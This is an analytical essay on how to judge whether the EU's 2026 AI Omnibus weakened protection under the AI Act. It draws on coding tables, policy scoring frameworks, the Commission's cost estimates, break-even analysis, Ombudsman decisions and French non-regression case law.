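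Two entries in the study's column concern proposed clauses that never became law. The first, difficulty with planning, came from the floating start date, which the negotiators dropped. The second concerns the companies' literacy duty, which the proposal replaced with encouragement, but the negotiators restored a duty. Anyone who cites the study against the AI Omnibus first needs to check whether the clause in question survived.

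According to Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, the Commission holds that simplification mainly makes existing rules clearer and does not change their objectives. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* takes a similar view of the proposal, describing amendments that affect only timing and procedure and leave unchanged the substantive obligations for "prohibited, high-risk, or limited-risk AI systems". Softening the literacy duty does not contradict this description, because that duty applies to all AI systems rather than to those categories specifically. But the description no longer fits the final law, which added two prohibitions and changed the definition that makes some systems high-risk.

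Raposo (2026) criticises the AI Act from the opposite side, arguing that it overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, but her assessment of the changes is also almost "neutral". *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* calls them "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels has only gained time. For Raposo this is a complaint, because the duties she objects to will still arrive. Kennedys presents the same assessment as a description, and Parliament's press office presents it as good news. Reactions to the wider simplification drive are similarly divided. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry finds it too slow while rights groups say it goes too far.

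Some of these disagreements are about facts, and a few are trivial. EDRi puts the delay for Annex III uses at fifteen months and Raposo puts it at seventeen, but the correct figure is sixteen. Such errors are a reason to code from the law rather than from commentaries on it.

A more important factual dispute is over why the rules were delayed. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, points out that the high-risk rules could legally apply without the missing standards that much of the debate treats as the obstacle. The rules do legally need a working enforcement structure in the member states, which was not fully in place. The reason for the delay affects the coding, because a sixteen-month pause gives the people drafting the standards time to finish if standards were the main problem, but rewards governments for being late if governments were.

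Other disputes are about predictions. EDRi and its allies expect providers to rush systems onto the market before the deadline to secure the exemption, and to describe risky industrial tools as mere optimisation. Both could happen, and the text permits the first. Someone could later count the launches in the autumn of 2027 and check how providers classified their systems. Until then, a coder should record that the incentive exists without estimating its size.

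The remaining disagreement is about how to weigh the changes, so rereading the text will not resolve it. EDRi and its allies accept that the failure clause for safety components is important, that the negotiators saved most of the registration duty, and that the abuse the new bans address is severe. They still call the revision as a whole a rollback because they consider delay "not a neutral administrative choice" and object to reopening a law before it applies. The legislators, who know the same clauses, give more weight to compliance costs and to the victims of image abuse.

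The choice of clauses also affects the result. The joint paper has no entry for the AI Office's inspection powers or for the stronger duty on original providers to help, though both are improvements by its own standards. Including them might well leave its overall conclusion unchanged. But a list drawn up by one side will usually leave out some of the other side's evidence, which is a good reason to start with every amendment in the law and discard the unimportant ones afterwards.

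### Scoring policy texts at scale

Coding one amending law by hand takes a few days. Comparing dozens of countries or hundreds of bills takes far longer, so researchers have built scoring systems. Two from 2026 use very different methods.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) keeps human readers but gives them strict instructions. The reader first fixes a cut-off date and lists every official document that counts, so that nobody can later add one to improve the score. The framework has 25 criteria in five categories: risk and safety, feasibility, scope, the rights of affected people, and economic and social effects. Each criterion has sub-criteria, which the reader scores from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that a proper search found no provision, 3 means that there is a concrete but incomplete provision, and 5 means that the documents specify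 who must do what and how. Every score needs a citation. If the search cannot settle whether a provision exists, the item counts as not scorable and is left out of the average, so that a country does not lose points because its documents are hard to find.

The total is a weighted average:

Total = sum of (category weight × criterion weight × sub-criterion weight × score)

By default each category has a weight of 20%, divided equally among its criteria. The rights category has four criteria, so fairness accounts for 5% of the total. The feasibility category has six, so enforceability accounts for 3.3%. Fairness therefore counts one and a half times as much as enforceability, simply because its category has fewer criteria.

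Prabhakar and colleagues want two readers to score independently and to calculate their agreement before they discuss it, using weighted Cohen's kappa. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders both used the four codes as often as they appear in the table of AI Omnibus amendments, they would agree on a third of the 15 rows by chance. If they agreed on 12 rows, or 80%, kappa would be 0.7. Weighted kappa suits an ordered scale because it treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. So far this is only a recommendation, and no group of raters has yet applied the framework to complete national portfolios, so there is no agreement figure or ranking of countries. The worked example covers one sub-criterion, legal force, on which the EU's AI Act and South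 Korea's AI Basic Act would get 5 and Singapore's voluntary framework 2.

The AI Act would score 5 both before and after the AI Omnibus, because it was binding law on both dates. The framework also counts instruments that a government has adopted by the cut-off date, even if they do not apply yet, so a sixteen-month delay might leave most scores unchanged. This makes the framework less useful for comparing two versions of one law, though it is not a defect in a tool for comparing countries.

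Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, use software to score policies. They chose 91 policies, mostly American, as models of five concerns: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and safety and security. They also defined 31 variables, such as testing requirements or whistleblower protection. The software splits each policy into overlapping 200-word passages and converts every passage and definition into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then compares each passage with each definition. A policy's score for each variable comes from the passage that most resembles that variable's definition.

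The highest-scoring concern matched the researchers' own classification for 73 of the 91 policies, a reasonable result, though the same policies had helped shape the definitions. The distinctions between concerns are also fine. The twenty policies filed under safety and security averaged 53.3 for that concern and 54.7 for national security. The researchers also tested the system on 883 American documents from a separate database and found broadly similar patterns.

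Carvão and colleagues also asked six commercial language models to score policies with the same definitions. On the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, their own system gave 50 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy, while Gemini 3 Pro gave 100 and 2.5. The models usually agreed on a policy's main theme but differed widely on everything else. Carvão and colleagues conclude only that their system is more consistent with its own definitions, not that it is better. They report no measure of agreement between human raters. The 24 experts they interviewed found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers.

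Carvão and colleagues suggest feeding successive versions of a bill into the tool as one use for it. This would be a risky way to judge a level of protection. As they state, the scores measure whether a topic is present, not whether a provision promotes it, restricts it or grants an exemption from it. "Providers shall register the system" and "providers need not register the system" would score alike because they share a topic. Changing 2026 to 2027 in a clause on dates would barely change the score. And because only the best passage counts, a legislature could delete the second and third safeguards on a topic without lowering the score. Such software is useful for finding the clauses that a human coder should examine.

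### What a stringency index adds

Environmental economists have been scoring the strictness of rules for longer. The best-known example is the environmental policy stringency index of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its current version covers thirteen policies, most of them on air pollution and climate, in three groups: policies that put a price on pollution, such as carbon taxes; limits, such as the permitted sulphur dioxide from a new coal plant; and public support for clean technology. The OECD scores each policy from 0, if the country doesn't have it, to 6, and sets the thresholds between scores by looking at the range of values that countries use. It then averages the scores within each group and weights the three groups equally.

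The OECD's index works because most of its components are numerical. A tax of €50 per tonne is stricter than one of €20, whatever the wording. Few duties in the AI Act are like that. One could put numbers on the start dates, the maximum fines and perhaps the number of uses listed in Annex III, but an "appropriate" level of accuracy has no numerical value until a standard sets one. An AI index built only from countable items would capture the delay and the lower fines well but miss the change in the literacy duty. The OECD's index also measures the rules as adopted, so a country that never inspects its power plants can still score highly.

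### How the weights decide the total

Any index needs weights, and the choice of weights can reverse the result. Suppose a coder scores five of the amendments from −2 (much weaker) to +2 (much stronger). The scores and weights below are invented.

| Change | Score | Equal weights | Delay matters most | Image abuse matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later high-risk dates | −2 | 20% | 40% | 15% |
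| Narrower safety component | −1 | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Softer AI literacy | −1 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| New bans | +2 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| AI Office powers | +1 | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| **Total** | | **−0.20** | **−0.50** | **+0.65** |

All three columns use the same scores. Even a modest shift in the weights can change the sign of the total. If the bans count for 28% instead of 20% and the other four changes share the rest equally, the total is just above zero.

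Even with equal weights, the total depends on how the coder lists the changes. The AI Omnibus contains two new bans, one on intimate images and one on child sexual abuse material. If the coder lists them separately, each with a score of +2, there are six equally weighted changes and the total becomes +0.17, although neither the law nor anyone's opinion of it has changed. The calculation also assumes that a −2 is twice as bad as a −1, but nobody has shown more than that it is worse.

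A sensible evaluator publishes the individual codes first, fixes the weights before scoring, and reports how much the weights would have to change to reverse the sign of the total. The total is informative if its sign stays the same under any weights a reasonable person might choose. In this example it doesn't, so it is more honest to report the table of codes without a total.

### A second case: Colorado

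Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, was the first broad US state law on AI in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. It requires developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers must also assess their systems' impact, tell people when a system is involved, and offer those who are turned down an explanation and a chance to appeal. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The duties were to start on 1 February 2026.

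In August 2025 the legislature met in a special session and, unable to agree on changes to the substance, passed Senate Bill 25B-004, which moved the start to 30 June 2026. The coding takes one line per question:

| Question | Change in August 2025 | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | None | Neutral |
| Strictness | None | Neutral |
| Start | 1 February to 30 June 2026 | Weaker |
| Who verifies | None | Neutral |
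| Penalty | None | Neutral |
| Remedy | None | Neutral |

The change was large for a person refused a loan in March 2026, even though five lines were coded neutral and only the date was coded weaker. The postponement left her with none of the law's protections, so the date was the only line that mattered to her. It also gave legislators another regular session in which to rewrite the duties. If they used that session to weaken the duties, the postponement did more than delay protections by five months. Any changes they made in 2026 need to be coded separately, against both the 2024 text and the postponed one.

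The case is also a good test of automated scoring. Carvão and colleagues found that Colorado's law had the broadest coverage of civil and human rights of any document in their collection, with scores above 67 on three of the five variables. The August 2025 act kept all the passages behind those scores, so by that measure Colorado protected people just as well in spring 2026 as it would have under the original timetable, although none of the duties had begun.

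## What impact assessments count and leave out

Comparing texts can show that the AI Omnibus delayed a duty, but not how the delay will affect people. In an impact assessment, officials considering a new law try to estimate such effects by studying their options and the costs and benefits they expect from each.

### How the EU procedure works

The Commission follows its own Better Regulation rules, set out in guidelines and a longer toolbox. According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025), the Commission must carry out an impact assessment when a proposal is likely to have significant economic, social or environmental effects and the Commission has a real choice between options. The recommendation arose from complaints about other laws.

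In its 2021 impact assessment for the original AI Act, the European Commission first defined the problem, which was that AI could endanger people's safety and rights in ways that existing law handled badly. It then described the baseline, meaning what would happen if the EU did nothing. Against that baseline, it estimated the costs and benefits of several options, which ranged from a voluntary label through binding rules for high-risk systems to binding rules for all AI. The Commission also drew on a public consultation, which must last at least twelve weeks.

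The last step is a review by the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a panel of Commission officials and outside experts that is independent of the department drafting the law. This check matters because the department that writes an assessment usually favors the law. The board rejected the first draft of the AI Act assessment in December 2020 and approved a revised one in March 2021.

The European Commission can skip an impact assessment for what its rules call good reasons, such as political urgency. It must then publish an analytical document with its evidence and cost estimates within three months of the proposal. For the two digital omnibus proposals, it published this document, *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), SWD(2025) 836, the same day as the proposals. The board had no impact assessment to review.

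### The standard cost model

Governments usually calculate the burden of paperwork with the standard cost model:

Annual cost = hours per task × hourly wage × number of firms × times per year

The European Commission used it for its proposal to abolish registration for supposedly harmless systems in high-risk categories. To estimate how many firms this would affect, it worked down from the whole economy:

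| Step | Firms |
|---|---|
| EU firms with ten or more employees | 1,650,000 |
| Of these, 13.5% use AI | 222,750 |
| A third of those also develop it | 74,250 |
| 10% of those have a high-risk system | 7,425 |
| 20% of those could claim the exemption | 1,485 |

Registration takes 2.5 hours at €40 an hour, so it costs each firm €100. If 1,485 firms do it once a year, the total is €148,500.

The number of firms and the share using AI come from official statistics, and the wage is a rounded-up official figure. The other inputs are assumptions. If 40% of the systems could claim the exemption instead of 20%, the saving would double. The calculation omits firms with fewer than ten employees and providers based outside the EU, so it underestimates the saving. It also assumes that every firm registers a new system each year, which probably inflates the estimate. These errors don't matter much because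 the total is small.

More seriously, the formula has no term for what the task achieves. The saving would be €148,500 whether nobody ever opened the register or inspectors used it to find a hundred wrongly classified recruitment programs. If the shorter entry that the final law requires takes an hour less, the saving is about €59,000.

### How the Commission calculated the savings

The European Commission quantified five of its proposed changes to the AI Act and said it had no reliable evidence for the rest.

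| Proposed change | Calculation | Saving a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter documentation for small mid-caps | 25% of €8,000 × 1,250 firms | €2.5 million |
| Later high-risk dates | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| No AI literacy duty for companies | €1,000 × 222,750 firms | €222.75 million |
| No registration of exempt systems | €100 × 1,485 firms | €0.15 million |
| More supervision by the AI Office | 62 fewer staff × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
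| **Total as published** | | **€297.2–433.2 million** |

More than half of the total saving comes from AI literacy, and that part depends on an assumed cost of €1,000 a firm. The Commission had surveyed companies that had pledged to meet some of the Act's requirements early, and received 44 responses. About 36% of those who answered the literacy question put their extra cost between zero and €10,000 a year, and 28% put it higher. The Commission then chose €1,000, reasoning that large companies were overrepresented and that many firms would train their staff anyway. These are good reasons to choose a lower figure, but they don't justify €1,000 specifically. At €300 a firm, the literacy saving would be €67 million, and at €3,000 it would be €668 million.

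The estimated saving from the later dates comes from the same survey. Without harmonised standards, 20% of respondents expected their compliance costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50–80% and 27% a rise of 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure. The Commission turned this into an average of 34% without explaining how. Using 80% for the top group, the midpoints for the next two and zero for those who gave no figure produces the same average. Leaving out that last group would raise the average to 57% and the saving to €113–340 million, so the Commission was cautious here. But the percentages fit a group of only 15 or 30 companies, so the estimate depends on the guesses of nine or eighteen of them.

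The Commission applied the 34% to cost estimates from 2021, which it describes as maximums. It acknowledges that there is no reliable calculation of the AI Act's real costs, because most of the Act had not yet applied.

The estimate of 1,250 small mid-caps looks like a mistake. The Commission starts with 38,000 such companies and says that 41% use AI, a third of those develop it, and 10% of the developers are affected, which gives about 520. Leaving out the 41% gives about 1,270, so someone probably forgot that step. The difference has little effect on the monetary estimate, but the 1,250 are included in the 8,250 additional companies that the Commission said would benefit.

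In the last item, the Commission counts supervision only as an expense. It assumed that without the change, ten member states would need ten specialists each and the other seventeen would need one each, 117 in all. It thought the AI Office could do the same work with 55. A central team may well be more efficient, especially for systems that companies launch across the EU at once. But if the smaller team misses more violations, people lose protection in practice while the calculated gain remains €3.7 million.

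The headline figure of €5 billion in savings by 2029, which covers both proposals, appears to count the savings from the later high-risk dates for too long. Multiplying the upper estimate of yearly savings for businesses, €1.336 billion, by three and adding €1.044 billion in one-off savings reproduces the figure. In that calculation, the later dates contribute €204 million a year for three years, or €612 million. But the postponement lasts sixteen months at most, so the upper estimate is €272 million even if every system gets the full sixteen months. The Commission did leave out one real saving, since companies also avoid the ordinary cost of compliance while the duties are postponed, but that money would have paid for protection.

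About €223 million of the published total also came from abolishing the companies' literacy duty and the registration duty, both of which survived in a weaker form in the law the EU adopted. In *EESC's Communication on a Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook*, the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, asks the institutions to assess substantial amendments throughout the legislative process, including those that negotiators add at the end.

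### The evidence that protection stays the same

The European Commission's discussion of protection takes up less than two pages and contains no numbers. It asked whether the amendments would change the benefits it had expected from the AI Act in 2021. It expected no change in the safety benefits, because the amendments would leave the Act's scope and substantive requirements alone. It expected at most a slight delay in the benefits for society in general. It accepted that the postponement could delay the positive effects on fundamental rights, but weighed this against the risk that the duties would be unworkable or extremely expensive without standards, which would restrict the freedom to conduct a business. It concluded that the delay "appears proportionate".

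The Commission gave a reasonable argument but didn't estimate how many people the delay might affect or how badly. It also didn't mention the delay when it discussed safety, although the postponed duties cover AI in medical devices and lifts. Its statement about scope was accurate for the proposal, but negotiators later narrowed the definition of a safety component, and the Commission's reasoning doesn't cover that change.

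The Commission expects no effect on safety, society or the environment because it considers the amendments "targeted". But a targeted amendment can still have a large effect. Changing one date in Article 113, for example, postponed nearly every duty of a high-risk provider.

The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, objects in *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) that the Commission claimed to have weighed costs against benefits but counted only savings. For example, companies that had already prepared for August 2026 may face new costs, and governments that take over the promotion of AI literacy will have to pay for it. The centre points out that under the Commission's own toolbox, officials who estimate savings should also assess benefits and indirect costs, so that savings don't come at the expense of what the rule achieves.

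In the Commission's defence, a full assessment would also have lacked data on the harm that the high-risk duties would prevent. But it could have dealt with that gap more openly, for example by using break-even analysis, a standard method for this.

### How many harms would cancel the savings

Break-even analysis is useful when the savings have a price but the harms are unknown. It asks how many extra harms it would take to cancel the savings:

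Break-even number = saving ÷ value of one harm

The table applies this to the Commission's figures. The values per harm are only examples.

| Change | Saving a year | Harms at €1,000 each | At €10,000 | At €100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No registration | €148,500 | 149 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Later high-risk dates | €68–204 million | 68,000–204,000 | 6,800–20,400 | 680–2,040 |
| No literacy duty | €222.75 million | 222,750 | 22,275 | 2,228 |
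| All five changes | €297.2–433.2 million | 297,200–433,200 | 29,720–43,320 | 2,972–4,332 |

If wrongly losing a job opportunity costs a person €10,000, fifteen extra victims a year across the EU would have cancelled out the savings from abolishing the register. A single recruitment program that its provider had wrongly declared harmless could produce that many in a week. We don't need to know the true number to see that the proposal risked a lot to save very little, and legislators were probably right to reject it.

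The postponement is harder to judge. By the Commission's method, it saves €91–272 million over sixteen months, so at €10,000 per harm it breaks even at between about 9,100 and 27,200 extra harms. The Commission's assumptions put the number of firms with high-risk systems at 7,425, which makes the break-even point between one and four extra harms per firm over the whole period. That is not many for a company whose program ranks thousands of applicants or borrowers, but it would be a disaster for one that makes a component for lifts. If the harm is a death, and preventing it is valued at €3 million, between 30 and 91 extra deaths would cancel out the saving.

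Only the extra harms count, and their number depends on how well providers would have complied under the old timetable. Break-even analysis can't determine that number, but it shows how large an effect the two sides are arguing about.

### Harms that are hard to price

The €10,000 figure was convenient, but it is hard to say where a better one would come from. To price a harm, economists use medical bills, lost earnings, court awards or surveys of what people would pay to avoid a risk. If the measure is lost earnings, wrongly rejecting a manager counts for more than wrongly rejecting a cleaner. What people would pay depends on how much money they have. And an applicant who never learns that a program rejected her because of her ethnicity can't put a price on that harm.

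An employer can discriminate against an applicant without her losing any money, for example if she finds a better job the following week. Even an accurate measure of her financial loss may then miss the discrimination. Compliance costs, by contrast, already have a price. An assessment that counts only what has a price will therefore tend to favour removing rules, even if everyone who works on it is impartial.

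Multi-criteria analysis does not require prices. The analyst scores each option on several criteria, including cost, and then weights the criteria. The scores in the following example are invented and run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Option for the Annex III duties | Cost to firms | Protection before December 2027 | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in August 2026 as planned | 1 | 4 | 2 |
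| Start once the Commission finds that standards are ready | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Start in December 2027 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Start in December 2027, except for duties that need no standards | 3 | 3 | 4 |

With equal weights, the last two options tie. The partial postponement scores highest if protection counts for more than a third of the total. The weights are as open to dispute here as in an index of legal texts. The method's main advantage is that it makes officials list the alternatives. A supermarket doesn't need a technical standard to tell job applicants that a program is ranking them, so the EU could have kept that duty on the old timetable. The Commission didn't consider this option in its analysis.

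### The case for going ahead without an assessment

According to the Jacques Delors Centre, the Commission argued that its amendments were technical and left no range of options it "could meaningfully" test and compare. It could also point to the 2021 assessment and to its consultations, which included a call for evidence, a panel of small firms and the survey. Its best argument was probably that it had little time. It published the proposals less than nine months before the high-risk duties were due to start, and a twelve-week consultation followed by a full assessment and a review by the board would have used up much of that period.

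Later events have undermined the claim about options. Parliament and the Council adopted neither the original rule nor the Commission's proposal on the start date, the literacy duty or registration, so there were at least three options for each. The argument about timing is convincing for the high-risk dates but not for everything else in the package. The literacy duty, for example, had applied since February 2025 and would not have changed in August 2026 if the Commission had taken longer.

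A missing assessment doesn't by itself make a law invalid. In *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019), Case C-482/17, the Court of Justice reviewed a firearms directive that the Commission had proposed without an assessment, days after the Paris attacks of November 2015. The Court upheld the directive and ruled that the legislature may go without an assessment if a particular situation requires it and the legislature has enough information to judge whether the measure is proportionate. That information can come from other sources, such as existing studies. The European Ombudsman cites the same judgment for the rule that the institutions must be able to show that they considered all the relevant factors.

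The AI Omnibus would probably pass this test. The approaching deadline was a particular situation, at least for the changes to the dates, and the legislators had the Commission's document, an opinion from the data protection authorities and a study by Parliament's researchers. But none of these sources estimated the harm from the delay, which is the weak point. The Jacques Delors Centre thinks omnibus laws are vulnerable for this kind of reason, especially where they reduce the protection of fundamental rights. Still, a court that intervenes only against manifest errors is unlikely to strike down a postponement because nobody estimated its harm. The period for asking the Court directly to annul the regulation ended in October 2026, although a national court can still ask it whether the regulation is valid.

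### The Ombudsman's three cases

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, can criticise a procedure even if the resulting law is valid. In November 2025, six days after the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared three sets of "urgent" proposals without impact assessments. They dealt with farm subsidies, migrant smuggling and companies' duties to check their supply chains. None concerned AI, but the supply-chain proposal is easily confused with the AI Omnibus because it belonged to a package called Omnibus I.

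The European Ombudsman found that the Commission had no definition of urgency and had used the word for situations ranging from violent protests by farmers to its own political priorities. In the supply-chain case, the only record of the decision to skip the impact assessment was an email that gave no reason. The Commission's departments had less than 24 hours to comment on that proposal, from a Friday evening to a Saturday evening, instead of the usual ten working days. For the farming proposal, the Commission consulted four farmers' organisations and no environmental groups. It published its analytical document seven months after the law was adopted.

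In February 2026, the Commission defended its claim that all three cases were urgent, but promised to record and explain future exemptions, consult stakeholders even in urgent cases and publish its evidence within three months. In April it published *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), a plan for revising the Better Regulation rules. Anjinho closed the cases on 23 June 2026 without further inquiries, but in the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), she objects that the plan still accepts "political context" as a ground for urgency, and that three months may be too long when a law passes within a few months. She plans to revisit the matter once the new rules exist.

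No complaint to the Ombudsman about the preparation of the AI Omnibus appears to be public as of December 2026. Two other complaints could be mistaken for one. *The Good Lobby's The Food & Feed Omnibus proposal challenged before the EU Ombudsman* describes a complaint by the consumer group Foodwatch about a food safety package. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026) records a complaint about how the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models treats energy consumption.

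Some of Anjinho's criticisms would not apply to the AI Omnibus. The Commission published its evidence with the proposal, invited comments from everyone and justified the lack of an impact assessment mainly by the technical nature of the changes, not by urgency. NGOs, trade unions and citizens used the call for evidence to warn against lowering protection. The Commission recorded their concern but did not investigate whether they were right.

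The April plan may make this more common. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on the Communication* promises more impact assessments but lighter treatment of "targeted" initiatives. The European Ombudsman describes these as proposals that make a law more efficient without significantly altering its objectives, and says the Regulatory Scrutiny Board will give only recommendations on them instead of a formal opinion. This is circular if the question is whether a revision preserves protection, because the Commission would have to decide that a proposal doesn't significantly alter the law's objectives before doing the analysis that could show otherwise.

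### Evaluation after the law applies

Relying on a forecast is less risky if someone later checks it. Under the "evaluate first" principle in the Better Regulation rules, the Commission should study how a law has worked before proposing to change it. It could not do this for the high-risk duties because they had not begun to apply, so any evaluation will have to come after the change.

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. An earlier report, due by 2 August 2028, covers narrower questions, such as whether to add new areas to the list of high-risk uses. The European Union's legislators postponed the duties in 2026 but left Article 112 unchanged, so the evaluators will have much less experience to study than legislators intended in 2024.

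| Months of experience with the high-risk duties | Annex III uses | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|
| By August 2029, original timetable | 36 | 24 |
| By August 2029, new timetable | 20 | 12 |
| By December 2028, new timetable | 12 | 4 |
| By August 2028, new timetable | 8 | 0 |

The December 2028 row is probably the most realistic for the main report, because evaluators need time to collect and analyse data and the Commission needs time to write. By then, the duties for AI in medical devices and lifts will have applied for four months, which is long enough to learn something about paperwork but very little about accidents. The exemption for systems already on the market reduces the evidence further, and the deadline for public authorities' existing systems falls a year after the report is due. Those four months will be of little use unless somebody collects suitable indicators from the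 start.

The Digital Fitness Check, a review of the EU's digital laws, will come sooner. The European Commission launched it alongside the omnibus proposals to examine the laws' cumulative effect on competitiveness and to find further rules to adjust. The Jacques Delors Centre says its adoption is planned for the first quarter of 2027. By then companies will have spent money preparing for the high-risk duties, which will not yet have protected anyone. A review then can find evidence of the duties' costs but not of their benefits, and the Commission could propose further changes on that basis two years before its own evaluation is due. The following full evaluation, the first that could draw on several years of high-risk duties, is due in August 2033.

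## Non-regression rules in environmental law

A *non-regression rule*, also called standstill, forbids public authorities to lower an existing level of protection, or allows it only on certain conditions. Such a rule can sometimes stop legislators from leaving people less protected, whereas an impact assessment can only alert them that a revision will do so. A court that applies the rule has to decide whether the new text protects less than the old one, so its judgments show how people make that comparison when a legal outcome depends on it. Trade, labour and human rights law have similar rules, but environmental law offers some of the most detailed comparisons.

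### The case for the principle and the main objection

In his 2012 article *Non-regression in environmental law*, the French law professor Michel Prieur argues that governments rarely admit to weakening environmental protection. He says they call it simplification, and do it by cutting the public's procedural rights or amending a rule until it no longer works. He argues that environmental treaties and statutes commit states to improvement, so a step backwards contradicts their purpose. He also relies on human rights law, which he reads as allowing states to extend a recognised right but not to withdraw it. By 2023 he could cite non-regression laws in Ecuador, Paraguay, Ivory Coast and Congo-Brazzaville, which he lists in *Commentaire de Principe de Strasbourg no. 32 (iv)*, a note for GNHRE, a network of environmental and human rights lawyers.

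The main objection to non-regression rules is that they are undemocratic. If today's majority can make a protection permanent, later majorities can't vote to remove it. Thomas Paine denied in the 1790s that any generation could bind posterity forever, and France's 1793 declaration of rights contained the same idea. French senators revived the idea when they debated the non-regression principle in 2016. López Ramón (2016) reports in *La aceptación legislativa del principio de no regresión ambiental en Francia* that one senator complained the principle would prevent Parliament from correcting bad decisions. Another asked whether every environmental law was good by definition, with thresholds that could only go up.

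Prieur replies that a generation that repeals its environmental laws leaves a more polluted country to the next one, which had no vote either. This is a good reply where damage is hard to undo, because a later parliament can restore the rule that protected a peat bog but cannot restore the bog itself. The reply is much weaker for a reporting form, which a later parliament can bring back within months if it proves useful. AI rules include both kinds of rule. A later law can restore a duty to test recruitment software, but it won't help the applicants whom employers have already wrongly rejected.

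Prieur would still allow the law to change. States could take a species off a protected list once it has recovered, or lift the ban on a substance that science has shown to be harmless. To tell such cases from real regressions, he wants every impact study to include a chapter that uses indicators of the state of the environment to demonstrate non-regression. Applying the principle therefore still requires someone to measure whether protection fell.

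### The French rule

France adopted the principle in August 2016 after more than two years of argument. As López Ramón recounts, the environment minister first feared lawsuits that would block projects, the Senate repeatedly rejected the principle, and a joint committee of the two houses split seven to seven. The National Assembly, which has the last word, then adopted it.

Article L. 110-1 of the Environment Code now provides that the protection secured by environmental laws and regulations may undergo only "constant improvement", in light of current scientific and technical knowledge. In practice, the courts ask only whether protection has fallen, although the text read literally would also forbid leaving it unchanged. The phrase about scientific knowledge, a late addition, leaves room for the exceptions that Prieur describes.

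Opposition members of parliament challenged the new provision before the Constitutional Council, which can review statutes before they take effect. They argued that if the principle bound Parliament, it violated national sovereignty, because only the constitution can limit the legislature, and that if it did not, it was an empty declaration with no place in a statute. The Council rejected both arguments in decision 2016-737 DC of 4 August 2016. The Sénat's summary of the ruling, *Décisions n° 2016-735 et 2016-737 DC du 4 août 2016* (2016), quotes the key passage, under which the principle binds the regulatory power, within the limits of the statutes on each subject. In France the government holds that power and uses it to issue decrees and ministerial orders, so the principle legally binds ministers but not Parliament.

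### How French judges compare old and new rules

In case No 404391 of 8 December 2017, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, compared two versions of the table that determines which construction projects need an environmental assessment. Some projects always need one, while for others an environmental authority decides case by case. A 2016 decree had relaxed the rules for racetracks and leisure facilities.

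| Project | Assessment before | Assessment after | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor tracks of 4 hectares or more | Always | Case by case | Allowed |
| Smaller motor tracks | Case by case | Never | Annulled |
| Leisure facilities for more than 5,000 people | Always | Case by case | Allowed |
| Leisure facilities for 1,001 to 5,000 people | Case by case | Never | Annulled |

The judges allowed case-by-case checks to replace automatic assessment because any project likely to have notable effects would still have to be assessed. A complete exemption was lawful only if projects of that type were unlikely to have such effects, given their nature, size and location. To rule out an exemption, it was enough that a small racetrack could do notable damage if built near vulnerable soil, plants or animals, and nobody had to show that one had done so.

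This test compares protection on paper. It assumes that the environmental authority will pick out the harmful projects. If the authority is overworked or lenient, the accepted change lowers protection in practice. The remedy was also blunt, because the judges struck the thresholds of 4 hectares and 5,000 people out of the decree. Read literally, the remaining text required a check even for a leisure facility for 500 people, which the old rules had not required.

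The court applied the same test in case No 420804 of 9 October 2019, which concerned French Guiana. Forest clearings above half a hectare had previously needed a case-by-case check, but the government exempted those of less than 20 hectares in farming zones and less than 5 hectares elsewhere. The court annulled the exemptions because the Guianese forest is so rich in species that even a clearing of a few hectares can have notable effects, and zoning the land for farming did not replace an assessment of the individual project.

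The most instructive case, which the Conseil d’État (2026) decided on 2 March 2026, concerns artificial lakes. A 2021 ministerial order set three conditions for creating a lake in a wetland, unless the purpose was to restore the wetland. The project had to serve a major public interest or bring benefits that outweighed the loss of the wetland's functions; there had to be no clearly better alternative for the environment at reasonable cost; and the developer had to reduce and compensate for the damage. In July 2024 the minister limited these conditions to lakes that take up at least one hectare of wetland.

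The judges first asked how many projects the exemption would cover. The ministry's own inventory showed that most bodies of water in France cover less than a hectare in total, so the exemption could apply to a large share of new lakes. The judges then asked whether small wetlands matter. The ministry did not dispute that they filter water, store carbon and shelter wildlife, or that 41% of the country's most notable wetland sites had deteriorated between 2010 and 2020. That percentage does not measure the effect of the 2021 order, which came later. The judges inferred a loss of protection from the number of projects and the value of what those projects could damage, without estimating how much wetland the change would destroy.

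The minister replied that other rules still protected wetlands, including the power of prefects (the state's local representatives) to oppose projects, regional water plans and the Natura 2000 network of nature reserves. The Conseil d’État refused to count them because they did not cover all the wetlands affected and had already been in force when the minister issued the 2021 order. The second reason applies well beyond wetlands, since a safeguard that exists both before and after a change makes no difference to the comparison. The same objection would apply to someone who defends the later start of the AI Act's high-risk duties by pointing to the GDPR or discrimination law, because both already applied when the EU adopted the Act.

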